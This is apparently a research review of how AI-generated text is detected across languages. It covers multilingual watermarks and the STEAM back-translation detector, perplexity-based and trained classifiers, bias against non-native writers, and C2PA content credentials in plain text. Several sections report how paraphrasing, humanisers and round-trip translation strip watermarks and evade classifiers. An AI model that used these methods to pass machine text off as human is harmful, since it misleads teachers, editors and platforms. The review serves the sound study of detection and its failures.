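Mohamed and Gubri (2025) argue in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* that watermarks described as multilingual protect text in only some languages. Earlier researchers had mostly tested them on languages with plenty of training text, such as French, German, Chinese and Japanese. Mohamed and Gubri added languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and found that detection after translation was usually worse in these languages. They attribute this to the tokenizer, whose vocabulary contains many whole English words but hardly any whole Tamil words.

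### Translation from English into 17 languages

The study used 500 English texts from the web and three open models: Aya-23 (8 billion parameters), LLaMAX-3 (8 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The models generated watermarked English text, which Google Translate then translated into 17 languages.

Mohamed and Gubri compared an ordinary green list with X-SIR, which gives a word and its translations the same score. They extended X-SIR's dictionary to all 17 languages. They also combined the two methods in X-KGW, which sorts whole clusters of translations into green and red lists, so that "grey", "gris" and "grau" are always on the same list. The table gives average results on Aya-23, with detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

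| Languages | Green list: AUC | Detected | X-SIR: AUC | Detected | X-KGW: AUC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (5) | 0.732 | 22.6% | 0.786 | 15.8% | 0.792 | 31.1% |
| Medium-resource (6) | 0.694 | 18.7% | 0.721 | 12.6% | 0.753 | 26.0% |
| Low-resource (6) | 0.673 | 15.2% | 0.689 | 10.9% | 0.739 | 22.4% |

Even in the group of languages where it did best (French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese), X-SIR caught only 16% of translated texts. In Tamil, its worst language, it had an AUC of 0.560 and caught 4.9% of texts, when guessing would catch 1%.

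X-SIR had a higher AUC than the ordinary green list in 14 of the 17 languages, but it detected fewer texts in all of them. The two watermarks may not have been equally strong before translation, so these results don't rank them fairly.

The resource labels are only a rough guide. Mohamed and Gubri assigned them according to the bilingual dictionaries available for each language, not by how much text a model has seen. X-SIR's AUC was 0.762 in Vietnamese, which is labeled low-resource, but only 0.679 in Japanese, which is labeled medium-resource. The highest AUC, 0.823, was in Dutch, also medium-resource. Without Bengali and Tamil, the low-resource group would average 0.738, higher than the medium-resource group. X-SIR's three weakest languages were Tamil, Hindi and Bengali, which all use Indian scripts, so how a tokenizer handles a script may matter more than the label.

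### How a tokenizer breaks the link between translations

Most tokenizers start from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. To build the vocabulary, a program repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the merged pair as a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size. By then, common English words are single tokens, but words from languages that were rare in the text are still split into several tokens.

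The English word "house" is a single token, and so are "maison" and "casa" in a tokenizer with good French and Spanish coverage. X-SIR's dictionary links the three, so they share a score. The Tamil word is வீடு (roughly "veedu"), written with two consonants and two vowel signs, each of which takes up three bytes. Every Tamil character begins with one of two byte pairs, which mostly identify the script. A tokenizer that has learned only those pairs and the single bytes that follow them splits வீடு into eight tokens, two for each character.

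The dictionary lists வீடு as a translation of "house", but none of the eight tokens in வீடு is a word, so there is nothing to put in the cluster. If the model wrote "house" because its cluster had a high score, the Tamil translation doesn't get that score. Adding the eight tokens to the cluster wouldn't fix this, because the same tokens occur in thousands of unrelated Tamil words.

Mohamed and Gubri counted how many dictionary words each tokenizer holds as whole tokens. Hebrew had the lowest share, at 0.13%. If a language has no whole-word tokens, X-KGW cannot form clusters and becomes an ordinary green list. On all three models, languages with more whole-word tokens tended to have higher AUCs after translation.

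A bigger vocabulary would help, but it would have to be very large. Including 10,000 whole words for each of 133 languages would take about 1.3 million tokens, roughly thirteen times the vocabulary that Aaronson described for OpenAI's models in 2022. Languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which build many forms from one stem, would need far more than 10,000 words each.

The tokenizer explanation is plausible but doesn't account for everything in the study. On Aya-23, Tamil gained the most from X-KGW, with its AUC rising from 0.575 to 0.737. If Tamil has almost nothing to cluster, it should have gained the least. The gain may instead come from how X-KGW derived its green words from the preceding text, which differed from the green list's method.

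Clustering may not help much even in well-covered languages. In another experiment, Mohamed and Gubri removed X-SIR's original five languages from its dictionary one at a time. Including a language raised its AUC by only about 0.01 on average on Aya-23, and lowered it by 0.025 on Llama 3.2. A shortage of whole-word tokens can explain why clustering fails in Tamil, but not why it does so little for French.

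On Llama 3.2, Bengali and Tamil even had X-SIR's highest AUCs, 0.825 and 0.749. These scores probably don't show that the watermark survived, because the ordinary green list, which has no way to link English to Tamil, had an AUC of 0.877 in Tamil on the same model. A single token makes up 21.5% of the tokens in Llama 3.2's Tamil texts, so a text's score may depend heavily on how the key classifies that token. A milder version of this effect may explain why the green list detected over 20% of French and German translations here, compared with 2–3% in Schäfer and colleagues' tests.

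*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) reports differences between languages even for watermarks made of invisible or lookalike characters. These marks need no tokenizer, so tokenizers are not the only reason watermarking results differ between scripts.

### STEAM: translating the suspect text back

Mohamed and Gubri's remedy, STEAM, leaves the watermark alone and changes only the detector. If someone has translated a marked English article into Bengali, translating it back into English can restore some of the watermark. The detector doesn't know which language the article started in, so it searches:

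1. It translates the suspect text into three starting languages and runs the ordinary watermark test on each translation.
2. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict how each untried language would score, on the assumption that languages with similar grammar and sounds give similar scores.
3. The detector tries the most promising language, updates the predictions and repeats, up to a limit of 20 languages out of 133.
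4. It keeps the highest score, after a correction for each language.

STEAM doesn't change how the model generates text, so it works with any watermark and can't affect the text's quality. It can also detect watermarks in texts translated years ago, provided the watermark's owner still has the key.

Compared with X-SIR and X-KGW, STEAM raised the AUC by 0.23 on average and the detection rate by 37 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. On Aya-23, it detected 41% of the Tamil translations, while X-SIR detected 5%.

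STEAM improved detection in every language on Aya-23, but it didn't close the gap between them. Its average detection rate was 74% in high-resource languages, 56% in medium-resource languages and 51% in low-resource languages. Korean had the lowest rate, at 29%. The spread between the groups is larger in percentage points than X-SIR's, but only because X-SIR detected so little in any language.

The main tests also don't prove that the search is as useful as it looks. The marked text was always English, so a detector that translated everything into English, as Al Ghanim and colleagues suggested, might have done nearly as well. The search would matter more for text translated from, say, Portuguese into Bengali.

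When Mohamed and Gubri removed English from the list of candidate languages, STEAM's AUC on Aya-23 fell to between 0.75 and 0.78, about the same as X-KGW's. But the paper's appendix gives AUCs of 0.96 and above for what appears to be the same test, and it isn't clear which figures are right. On Llama 3.2, STEAM clearly failed for one language, Arabic, where it caught only 7.8% of the translations.

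### False positives from taking the highest of 20 scores

If each of STEAM's tests wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, 20 independent tests flag at least one translation of an unmarked text with probability

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The real figure would be lower, because 20 translations of one article resemble each other, but it would still exceed 1%. Bringing the overall rate back to 1% with 20 independent tests would require a false positive rate of 0.05% per test. That would raise the threshold from about 2.3 standard deviations to 3.3, and a weakly marked text might no longer reach it.

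Mohamed and Gubri set the threshold for the final score to give a 1% false positive rate, so their detection rates already include this penalty. A provider that added STEAM to its detector but kept its old threshold would wrongly flag many more human-written texts.

Some languages also score high regardless of the text. If the key puts a very common Tamil fragment on the green list, every Tamil translation gets a high score, and the search will keep choosing Tamil. Mohamed and Gubri therefore translated 500 human-written texts into each candidate language and subtracted the average score of those translations from any score in that language. With this correction, the search identified the original language 83.5% of the time, up from 38.6%. The average detection rate rose from 34% to 64%, although the AUC rose only from 0.90 to 0.95.

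Subtracting the average score doesn't correct for differences in how much scores vary. If a few tokens make up much of a Tamil text, their scores rise and fall together, so unmarked Tamil texts may vary more around their average than English ones do. The highest score would then still come from a language like Tamil too often. The test sets of 500 texts are too small to confirm this at stricter thresholds, since a 1% false positive rate is only five texts.

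STEAM's scores seem to depend on more than the watermark. When Mohamed and Gubri divided the texts into thirds by length, the detection rate on Aya-23 averaged about 80% for the shortest third and 33% for the longest, even though longer texts should be easier to detect. The thirds may differ in some other way, such as subject or the amount of repetition, but the exact detection rates deserve some caution until someone explains the reversal.

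### Translation quality, repeated translation and cost

In most of the tests, Google Translate produced both the suspect text and the back-translations. A real detector wouldn't know which translator someone had used, so Mohamed and Gubri repeated the experiment using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the back-translations. The detection rate rose in 16 of the 17 languages, by up to 19 points for Russian, and fell by 4 points for Japanese. They suggest that DeepSeek's translations are better and so restore more of the original wording.

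The low-resource languages gained 12 points on average and the high-resource ones gained 5, so poor translation probably explains part of the gap that STEAM leaves. That part may shrink as translation improves, even if the watermark and tokenizer stay the same.

Texts are sometimes translated more than once before they reach a reader, and someone who knew about STEAM could add a translation on purpose. After a second translation, the AUC stayed above 0.80, which Mohamed and Gubri describe as robust, but the detection rate fell from 55–59% to 16–40%. Each extra translation replaces more of the wording, and a single translation back into English can't undo that. STEAM also isn't designed to handle paraphrasing, which would remove still more of the original wording.

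Checking a single text with STEAM costs little. Google Translate was free in the experiments, and 20 translations of one text cost 6 cents with DeepSeek, 18 cents with GPT-5 mini and 22 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At DeepSeek's price, a university could check 10,000 essays for $600. A platform with a million new posts a day would pay $60,000 a day, so it would probably use STEAM only on posts that already looked suspicious.

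### Text written in another language from the start

Many people ask a chatbot for text in their own language. That text isn't translated before detection, so X-SIR's missing clusters matter much less. Whether the watermark works then depends on how well the model writes the language and how much choice it has at each token.

The broadest evidence comes from *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which tested six watermarks on three open models in 11 languages, including Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Arabic. When the models continued a sentence, four of the six watermarks had average detection rates above 93% on every model, at a 1% false positive rate. Their detection rates didn't fall much below 80% in any language. SynthID-Text's rate was at least 99% in every language.

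*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) also found, in a smaller test with fewer than 100 texts per language, that a publicly checkable watermark remains effective in lower-resource languages. So watermarks can work even in languages that aren't close to English.

The results were much worse when chatbot versions of the same models answered questions written by native speakers. The green list's average detection rate fell from between 97% and 99% to between 39% and 69%, depending on the model. SynthID-Text performed best, with averages of 91%, 60% and 94%, but in its worst language on the weakest model it detected only 42%. These results are more relevant because the test is closer to how people use chatbots.

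Nemecek and colleagues attribute the fall to higher entropy in the chatbots' answers, but lower entropy seems more likely, since higher entropy normally makes a watermark stronger. Gemma 3 had the lowest detection rate for five of the six watermarks, and Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that its output has very low entropy. The chatbots' answers were also somewhat shorter, which may also have contributed to the fall.

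No single language was consistently the hardest for watermark detection. With X-SIR on one model, the detector caught 82% of the Hindi continuations and only 17% of the English ones. For several watermarks, detection in the continuation tests depended most on whether the model kept writing in the prompt's language. One model continued Turkish sentences in Turkish only 57% of the time. A model that performs poorly in a language may also have fewer good words to choose from, which leaves less room to embed a watermark.

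Part of the apparent failure comes from using one threshold for all languages. Unmarked texts score higher in some languages than in others, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them in the highest-scoring language misses many marked texts in the rest. In the X-SIR example, the average detection rate was 22% with a shared threshold and 79% with a separate one for each language. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) also warns that the same content may give different detection statistics in Chinese or Arabic than in English. Separate thresholds take little effort to use, but a provider needs enough unmarked text in each language to set them.

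A watermark can also damage the prose more in some languages than in others. Nemecek and colleagues compared marked and unmarked texts with three automated measures of quality. The language whose quality suffered most varied between watermarks and models, but on their main measure it was never English. Green-list watermarks tended to do more damage in languages that need more tokens per sentence. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, the green list interferes with 60 choices instead of 20. The tokenizer therefore matters even without translation, though here it affects quality more than detection.

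A larger model doesn't necessarily solve either problem. Nemecek and colleagues repeated some continuation tests on a model ten times the size with the same tokenizer. Quality improved, but the green list's detection rate in its worst language fell from 88% to 79%.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the trade-off between quality and detection by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with Aaronson's watermark in English, Spanish, French and Russian. At a temperature of 1.2, a typical English rewrite had a watermark score that unmarked text would reach about once in 140 million tries, and its similarity to the original was 0.946, where 1 means identical meaning. At a temperature of 1.0, a typical Russian rewrite had both a weaker mark, with a score that unmarked text would reach once in 95,000 tries, and a lower similarity of 0.888.

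Aaronson's scheme follows the model's own probabilities, so the watermark itself probably didn't damage the Russian text. The higher temperature may have, because it strengthens the mark by making less likely words more common, and a model that is weaker in Russian has fewer good alternatives. Fernandez and colleagues offer another possible reason: their similarity measure is more accurate for English. In a later study, Sander and colleagues asked people to compare answers with and without Meta's TextSeal watermark in five languages. They found no perceptible difference in quality across 6,000 comparisons, though both answers in a pair could still have been mediocre.

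In *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) try to fit their watermark, LUNA, to each language's grammar. LUNA uses SynthID-Text's tournament but varies the number of rounds at each token. After "a quiet", an English sentence almost always continues with a noun, so LUNA runs 5 rounds. After a Korean object marker, the next word could be a verb, an adverb or a modifier, so LUNA can run up to 30. The detector uses a program that labels parts of speech to work out the same number of rounds from the text.

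The tests covered English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic. LUNA had an average AUC of 0.996 and detected 98.7% of marked texts at a 5% false positive rate. SynthID-Text and the green list did slightly better, at over 99%. But LUNA changed the text's perplexity by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.46 for SynthID-Text and 1.29 for the green list. The tests used a separate small model for each language, so the results provide little evidence about which languages are harder to mark.

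LUNA applies only a weak watermark where grammar leaves little choice, even if many words would fit. After "a quiet", for example, the next word may have to be a noun, but it could be "street", "room", "evening" or "man". Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only grammatical choice, and they do not guarantee that the watermark survives paraphrasing or translation. They leave lower-resource languages to future work because LUNA needs a reliable part-of-speech tagger and a large collection of text for each language, which these languages lack.

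## Whether classifiers can recognise rewritten AI text

A classifier may recognise AI text even after a rewrite has removed its watermark, because the new version may still read like machine prose, especially if a program produced it. But a classifier can also mistake a person's writing for AI text if it is plain or formulaic.

Some classifiers measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others learn from examples of human and AI writing.

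### Predictability tests

Language models tend to choose likely words, while people choose unlikely ones more often. A predictability test runs the text through a language model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, d₁ to d_N, the average surprise is

−(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A low average counts as a sign of AI. Perplexity is the exponential of this number.

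In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the average surprise of Czech texts, which is lower when the wording is more predictable. Human texts from a national corpus, mostly newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. The standard deviation was under 0.3 in both groups, so they hardly overlapped. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged only 2.34, because conventional prose is predictable even when people write it. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the first two groups would wrongly flag about 85% of those abstracts as AI-generated.

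Later tests try to allow for the effect of a text's subject on how probable a model rates it. DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Altering a model's own output usually makes it less probable under that model, while altering human text has a less consistent effect. Binoculars uses two related language models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by a measure of how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both figures, so the ratio changes less than the first figure alone.

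### Trained classifiers

Developers of trained classifiers, such as Pangram, usually start with an existing language model and adjust it on labelled examples. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and its makers repeatedly retrain it on human passages that are hard to tell from AI text. GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within the text.

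Classifiers can be trained on rewritten text. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 paraphrasing programs and "humanisers", which rewrite AI text so that classifiers take it for human writing. Many existing classifiers failed to recognise the rewritten text as AI-generated. A classifier trained with rewritten examples also recognised the output of humanisers that were not in its training data. The researchers work for the company that makes the Pangram classifier, so independent tests are better evidence.

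### What one paraphrase did in 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing program and tested it on texts of 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of texts by GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. It detected 4.6% after one thorough paraphrase and 28.7% after a milder one that changed roughly a fifth of the words. The thorough paraphrase was much less effective against the green-list watermark, whose detection rate fell from 100% to 57.2%.

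DetectGPT's sharp drop in detection is limited evidence of what paraphrasing does, because the test was already failing on text from better models. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected none of the unaltered GPT-3.5 texts. OpenAI's own classifier and GPTZero were also too unreliable to depend on, even for unedited text. OpenAI's classifier detected 30% of the GPT-3.5 texts before the thorough paraphrase and 15.6% after it, while GPTZero's detection rate fell from 7.1% to 1.8%.

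### Current classifiers on rewritten text

Commercial classifiers have become much better at detecting unedited AI text. Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions on 297 passages of about 500 words, which three leading models wrote from short, plain requests. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, each tool missed between 10% and 18% of passages overall, and at least 24% of scientific ones. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing.

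Two independent studies of humanised text reached opposite results for Pangram. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran AI versions of 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, through one commercial humaniser. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of AI passages in any genre before humanising, but missed about half or more in most genres afterwards.

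In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different humaniser on abstracts of academic articles. The table shows their results for 306 abstracts from 2013–15, which people must have written without a chatbot.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI reworded the abstract | 64% | 38% |
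| AI reworded it with the full article at hand | 80% | 45% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after humanising | 1.5% | 4% |

Findings on Pangram most likely disagree because the studies used different humanisers. Classifier and humaniser companies also keep updating their products, and Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date. A classifier's success against one humaniser is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against another, or in a later year.

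Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanised abstracts were still accurate. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) points out that a changed number or a missing name can make a text false while barely changing its overall meaning. Some of the abstracts that escaped detection may have been too inaccurate for an honest scientist to use, though a student in a hurry might not notice the errors.

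People who reword a text for ordinary reasons probably remove less of its machine style. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small language model made ChatGPT's text easier for every classifier tested to recognise, because the rewriting added its own stylistic patterns. Heavier rewriting moved scores towards the threshold, where classifications become unreliable.

Detectors that measure how predictable a text is remain weak at recognising rewrites. *Humanized but Still True?* compared human-written US federal texts with rewrites of the same content by current models. Neither Binoculars nor a faster version of DetectGPT reached an AUC above 0.8. If the scores for human texts and rewrites follow bell curves of equal width, each detector would catch at most 13% of the rewrites at a 1% false positive rate.

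*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of ordinary rewriting, covering eight languages, three kinds of paraphrasing and round-trip translation. Its F1 scores are averaged over the human and AI texts, so a classifier that never flags anything still scores about 33. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the best two trained classifiers scored 99.5 on unaltered text and 64 on rewritten text. Binoculars fell from 60 to 41.

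If the test set had equal numbers of human and AI texts and the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a score of 64 corresponds to detecting about 36% of the rewrites, and a score of 41 to about 8%. So even a classifier that is nearly perfect on unedited text may miss most reworded text. Round-trip translation lowered scores less than any of the three kinds of paraphrasing, perhaps because it keeps more of the original wording.

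### Classifiers in other languages

Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, tested 37 classifiers in 11 languages on texts from MULTITuDE, a collection of about 8,000 human news texts and 66,000 AI-generated ones. Among the better classifiers, about 21% of previously detected texts went undetected after round-trip translation, and 10% after paraphrasing by ChatGPT.

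ChatGPT's paraphrases probably did less damage because the trained classifiers had learned from text by the same family of models, so paraphrasing replaced one familiar machine style with another. The test also used looser thresholds than anyone should use to accuse a writer. The classifiers trained on several languages had an average AUC of 0.937 on unaltered text and about 0.907 after round-trip translation. Under the bell-curve assumption, they would catch 44% of unaltered texts and 32% of translated ones at a 1% false positive rate. Adding round-trip translations to the training data brought the AUC back to 0.939 on text translated by the same program, but only to 0.923 on text translated by another.

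Classifiers trained only on English were the most fragile. Their AUC fell by an average of 14.7% across eight kinds of alteration, including translation and paraphrasing, compared with 5.8% for classifiers trained on English, Spanish and Russian together. The English-only classifiers' AUC fell by 3.9% on English texts and 23.6% on Dutch ones.

A trained classifier learns whatever separates human text from AI text in its training data. In English, that includes words and phrases that AI text uses often and that have no counterpart in other languages. Other clues, such as even sentence lengths, may carry over, but what counts as even differs between languages. A threshold that suits English writers may therefore flag nearly all writers in another language, or none of them.

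Predictability tests have a similar problem. If the scoring model predicts a language poorly, human and AI text score as about equally predictable. The tokenizer may make this worse. When it splits each word into many fragments, the later fragments are easy to guess, so text scores as more predictable on average whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found all of these failures in Kazakh, using human passages written before ChatGPT was released and text from several current models. "Adjusted" in the table means Ozaman set the threshold to give 1% false positives on other Kazakh texts.

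| Classifier | Threshold | Human text flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR, trained on English | Default | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Fakespot, trained on English | Default | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| HC3, trained on English | Default | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars, using Qwen3 | Adjusted | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars, using Gemma 4 | Adjusted | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | Default | 7.6% | 100% |
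| Ozaman's combined classifier | Adjusted | 0.9% | 85.2% |

TMR gave higher AI scores to human passages than to AI passages more often than not. Even with adjusted thresholds, none of the English-trained tools caught more than 1.3% of AI text. Binoculars did well with one scoring model but no better than guessing with another.

Training on Kazakh solved most of the problem, but the AI examples were shorter than the human ones, so mDeBERTa learned to associate short texts with AI. It flagged 24% of human passages as AI when Ozaman cut them to 50 words. The combined classifier avoids much of this error, but it caught only 61% of text from two models built for Kazakh. Ozaman chose the combined classifier's design after seeing test results, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

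The best classifier in Wu and colleagues' test lost only about two points of F1 on languages missing from its training data. It started from a model already trained on many languages, and all eight languages in the test have plenty of text. It lost about 20 points when it also had to recognise human writing that AI had polished. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) found that training on Central European languages gave the best results in those languages and the most resistance to alteration.

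### Translated text

If someone has an AI-written article translated from English into Russian, a classifier has to judge the translation program's Russian. There is little direct evidence on how often classifiers miss such text. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained classifiers lost 12–13 points of accuracy after ChatGPT's answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased. That figure doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of summary or paraphrase.

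Classifiers have difficulty recognising machine translations, even when that is their only task. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a Russian collection in which classifiers identified machine translations with 62% accuracy and freely generated text with 99%. A translation program has to follow the source sentence by sentence, which leaves less room for its own stylistic patterns or a watermark. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that models trained to distinguish machine translation from human translation often fail on unfamiliar subjects and translation programs, particularly in low-resource languages.

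The same weakness gives some protection to people who write a text themselves and have a program translate it. If machine translations usually pass as human, a classifier will flag few of their texts. But a chatbot may leave more of its own style in the text than an ordinary translation program does. Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts from 2013–15 after an AI model had only reworded them, and a chatbot that translates an abstract chooses every word. Karr and colleagues did not test translation, so this risk is an inference.

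Such a flag, like a translating model's watermark, correctly indicates that AI produced the wording, but a teacher or editor may take it to mean that AI also produced the ideas. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes a similar problem for Arabic writers who use AI only to improve readability.

Translated text also gets into the human samples that developers use for training and testing. Ozaman checked 52 randomly chosen passages from the Kazakh collection of human text, all older than ChatGPT, and judged that five read like machine translation. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat machine translation as human, and a test on the same data will count that as correct. Kirichenko reviewed 73 studies and found no estimate of false positives that covered both formal and translated Russian prose.

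### False accusations of non-native writers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven classifiers on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the classifiers wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven.

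Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to predictability, since people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this, in which simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the classifiers flag them much more often. The two groups of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so part of the original gap may have other causes. Turnitin, which sells a classifier to universities, replied that its tool showed a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

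At least one newer tool shows this bias too, though less severely. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial classifier, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relation to how predictable the essays were, so some other feature of the essays must have caused the flags.

The bias did not appear in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that chance could easily explain. The non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones, probably because grammatical errors reduced predictability more than simple vocabulary increased it. Such errors are easy to make in Czech because its words have many endings. A test for bias in one language therefore doesn't establish whether detectors are biased in another.

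*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. On manuscripts from before 2023, the false positive rates of 13 public classifiers ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a basic predictability test. Professional editing raised one classifier's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the same person had written both versions. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data. The data include no comparable group of native writers, so the study shows how strongly the results depend on the tool, but not how large the bias against non-native writers is.

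The best commercial classifiers may no longer mistake second-language writing for AI text, but the favourable tests don't establish this. Epoch AI found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero, but it used writing by well-known authors. Karr and colleagues used published abstracts and didn't record the writers' first languages. Testing current versions on essays by second-language students would be more informative than either study.

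### Why a classifier's errors are harder to bound

Classifiers can be used on AI text that never had a watermark. They also have some chance of recognising watermarked text after a rewrite has destroyed the watermark, provided the rewrite still reads like AI.

A university that acts whenever either a watermark detector or a classifier flags an essay accepts the false positives of both. Suppose the watermark detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the classifier has one of 1%. Up to 110 of 10,000 honest essays would be flagged, about 100 of them by the classifier. The watermark detector's low error rate therefore does little to help a student unless the university reports the two results separately.

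A classifier's makers have to measure its false positive rate on human writing, while a provider can calculate the rate for its watermark. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that this protects non-native writers, because the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of text. The provider still has to correct for repeated phrases.

Small samples can't establish a very low false positive rate. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a tool that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent passages without a false flag, and the result would apply only to similar writing.

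Recent writing is even less useful for this purpose, because nobody knows which of it is human. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original 2023–25 abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study, with rates ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or the classifier may mistake their style for AI, and the data can't show which.

The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts an institution counts as AI. Pangram and GPTZero can return "mixed" for a text that seems partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for both tools' "AI" labels. Counting "mixed" as AI raised Pangram's rate considerably, and counting both "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's about tenfold. A "mixed" verdict would be most useful for lightly rewritten text, but it is also least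 safe to act on there.

Changes unrelated to authorship can also alter a verdict. Kirichenko had the same models write Russian texts for the same tasks under different instructions. Changing the instructions lowered the scores from three scoring methods and raised those from a fourth. In another test, removing emphasis markers changed what the software treated as a heading, and its verdict changed from a confident "AI" to "human" although the words stayed the same.

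An average false positive rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among students. A classifier may flag an honest student because of their writing style, which will be much the same in the next essay, whereas a student falsely flagged by a watermark detector is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged again. A rate of 1% could mean that every student faces a small risk, or that one student in a hundred is flagged on every essay. In the second case, a teacher who checks several of the student's essays to be sure will only become more confident in a false accusation.

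## Whether content credentials and provider logs survive rewriting

Content credentials and provider logs rely on a record that the provider makes when its model produces the text, whereas classifiers make mistakes because they have to infer the text's origin from its style. Rewording the text doesn't alter the provider's record, but it can make it impossible to match the text to that record.

### How a credential works for a document

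C2PA is the name of both the standard and the coalition that publishes it. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) sets out how software attaches a credential to a file. If a model produces a PDF report, the provider's software does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, for example that an AI model created the content.
2. It runs the file's bytes through a hash function, leaving out the bytes that will hold the credential, and adds the result to the statements. A common choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
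3. It lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the statements, the claim and the signature in the file.

A checking program verifies the signature, recomputes the text's hash and compares it with the signed one. If even one letter has changed, the hashes don't match and the check fails. A watermark weakens gradually as more words change, but the hash check fails after any edit, from a corrected comma to a complete rewrite, regardless of the text's length.

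A credential's signed statements remain readable after a failed check, so a reader might suspect that an AI model wrote an earlier version of the text. This is weak evidence, because anyone can move a credential from one file to another, which makes the check fail in the same way. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) advises against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence, even for unaltered files.

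A content credential can survive rewriting only if every program that handles the text supports the C2PA standard and nobody removes the credential. An editing program that supports C2PA can sign a new credential for the changed file and include the old one in its history. A translation program could do the same, so a Spanish translation of an English report would carry its own valid credential and the original's.

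The specification also provides a way to recover lost credentials. A provider can keep a copy in an online repository, and a checker can look for it using an invisible watermark in the content or a "fingerprint" computed from the content. A fingerprint can work well for a resized photograph, but for reworded text it would have to match similar wording or meaning, which amounts to searching a provider log. A watermark in reworded text would have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

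### Credentials in plain text

Copying text out of a file strips its credential, even if the wording doesn't change. C2PA has tried to solve this problem. When C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 in February, it listed plain text documents among the newly supported file types. But C2PA's implementation guidance for that version still gives text as an example of a format that can't hold a credential, and recommends storing the credential in a separate repository.

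*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains the new scheme to the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally control how the preceding character looks. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the scheme turns each byte of the credential into one selector. When someone copies the text, the selectors can be copied with it.

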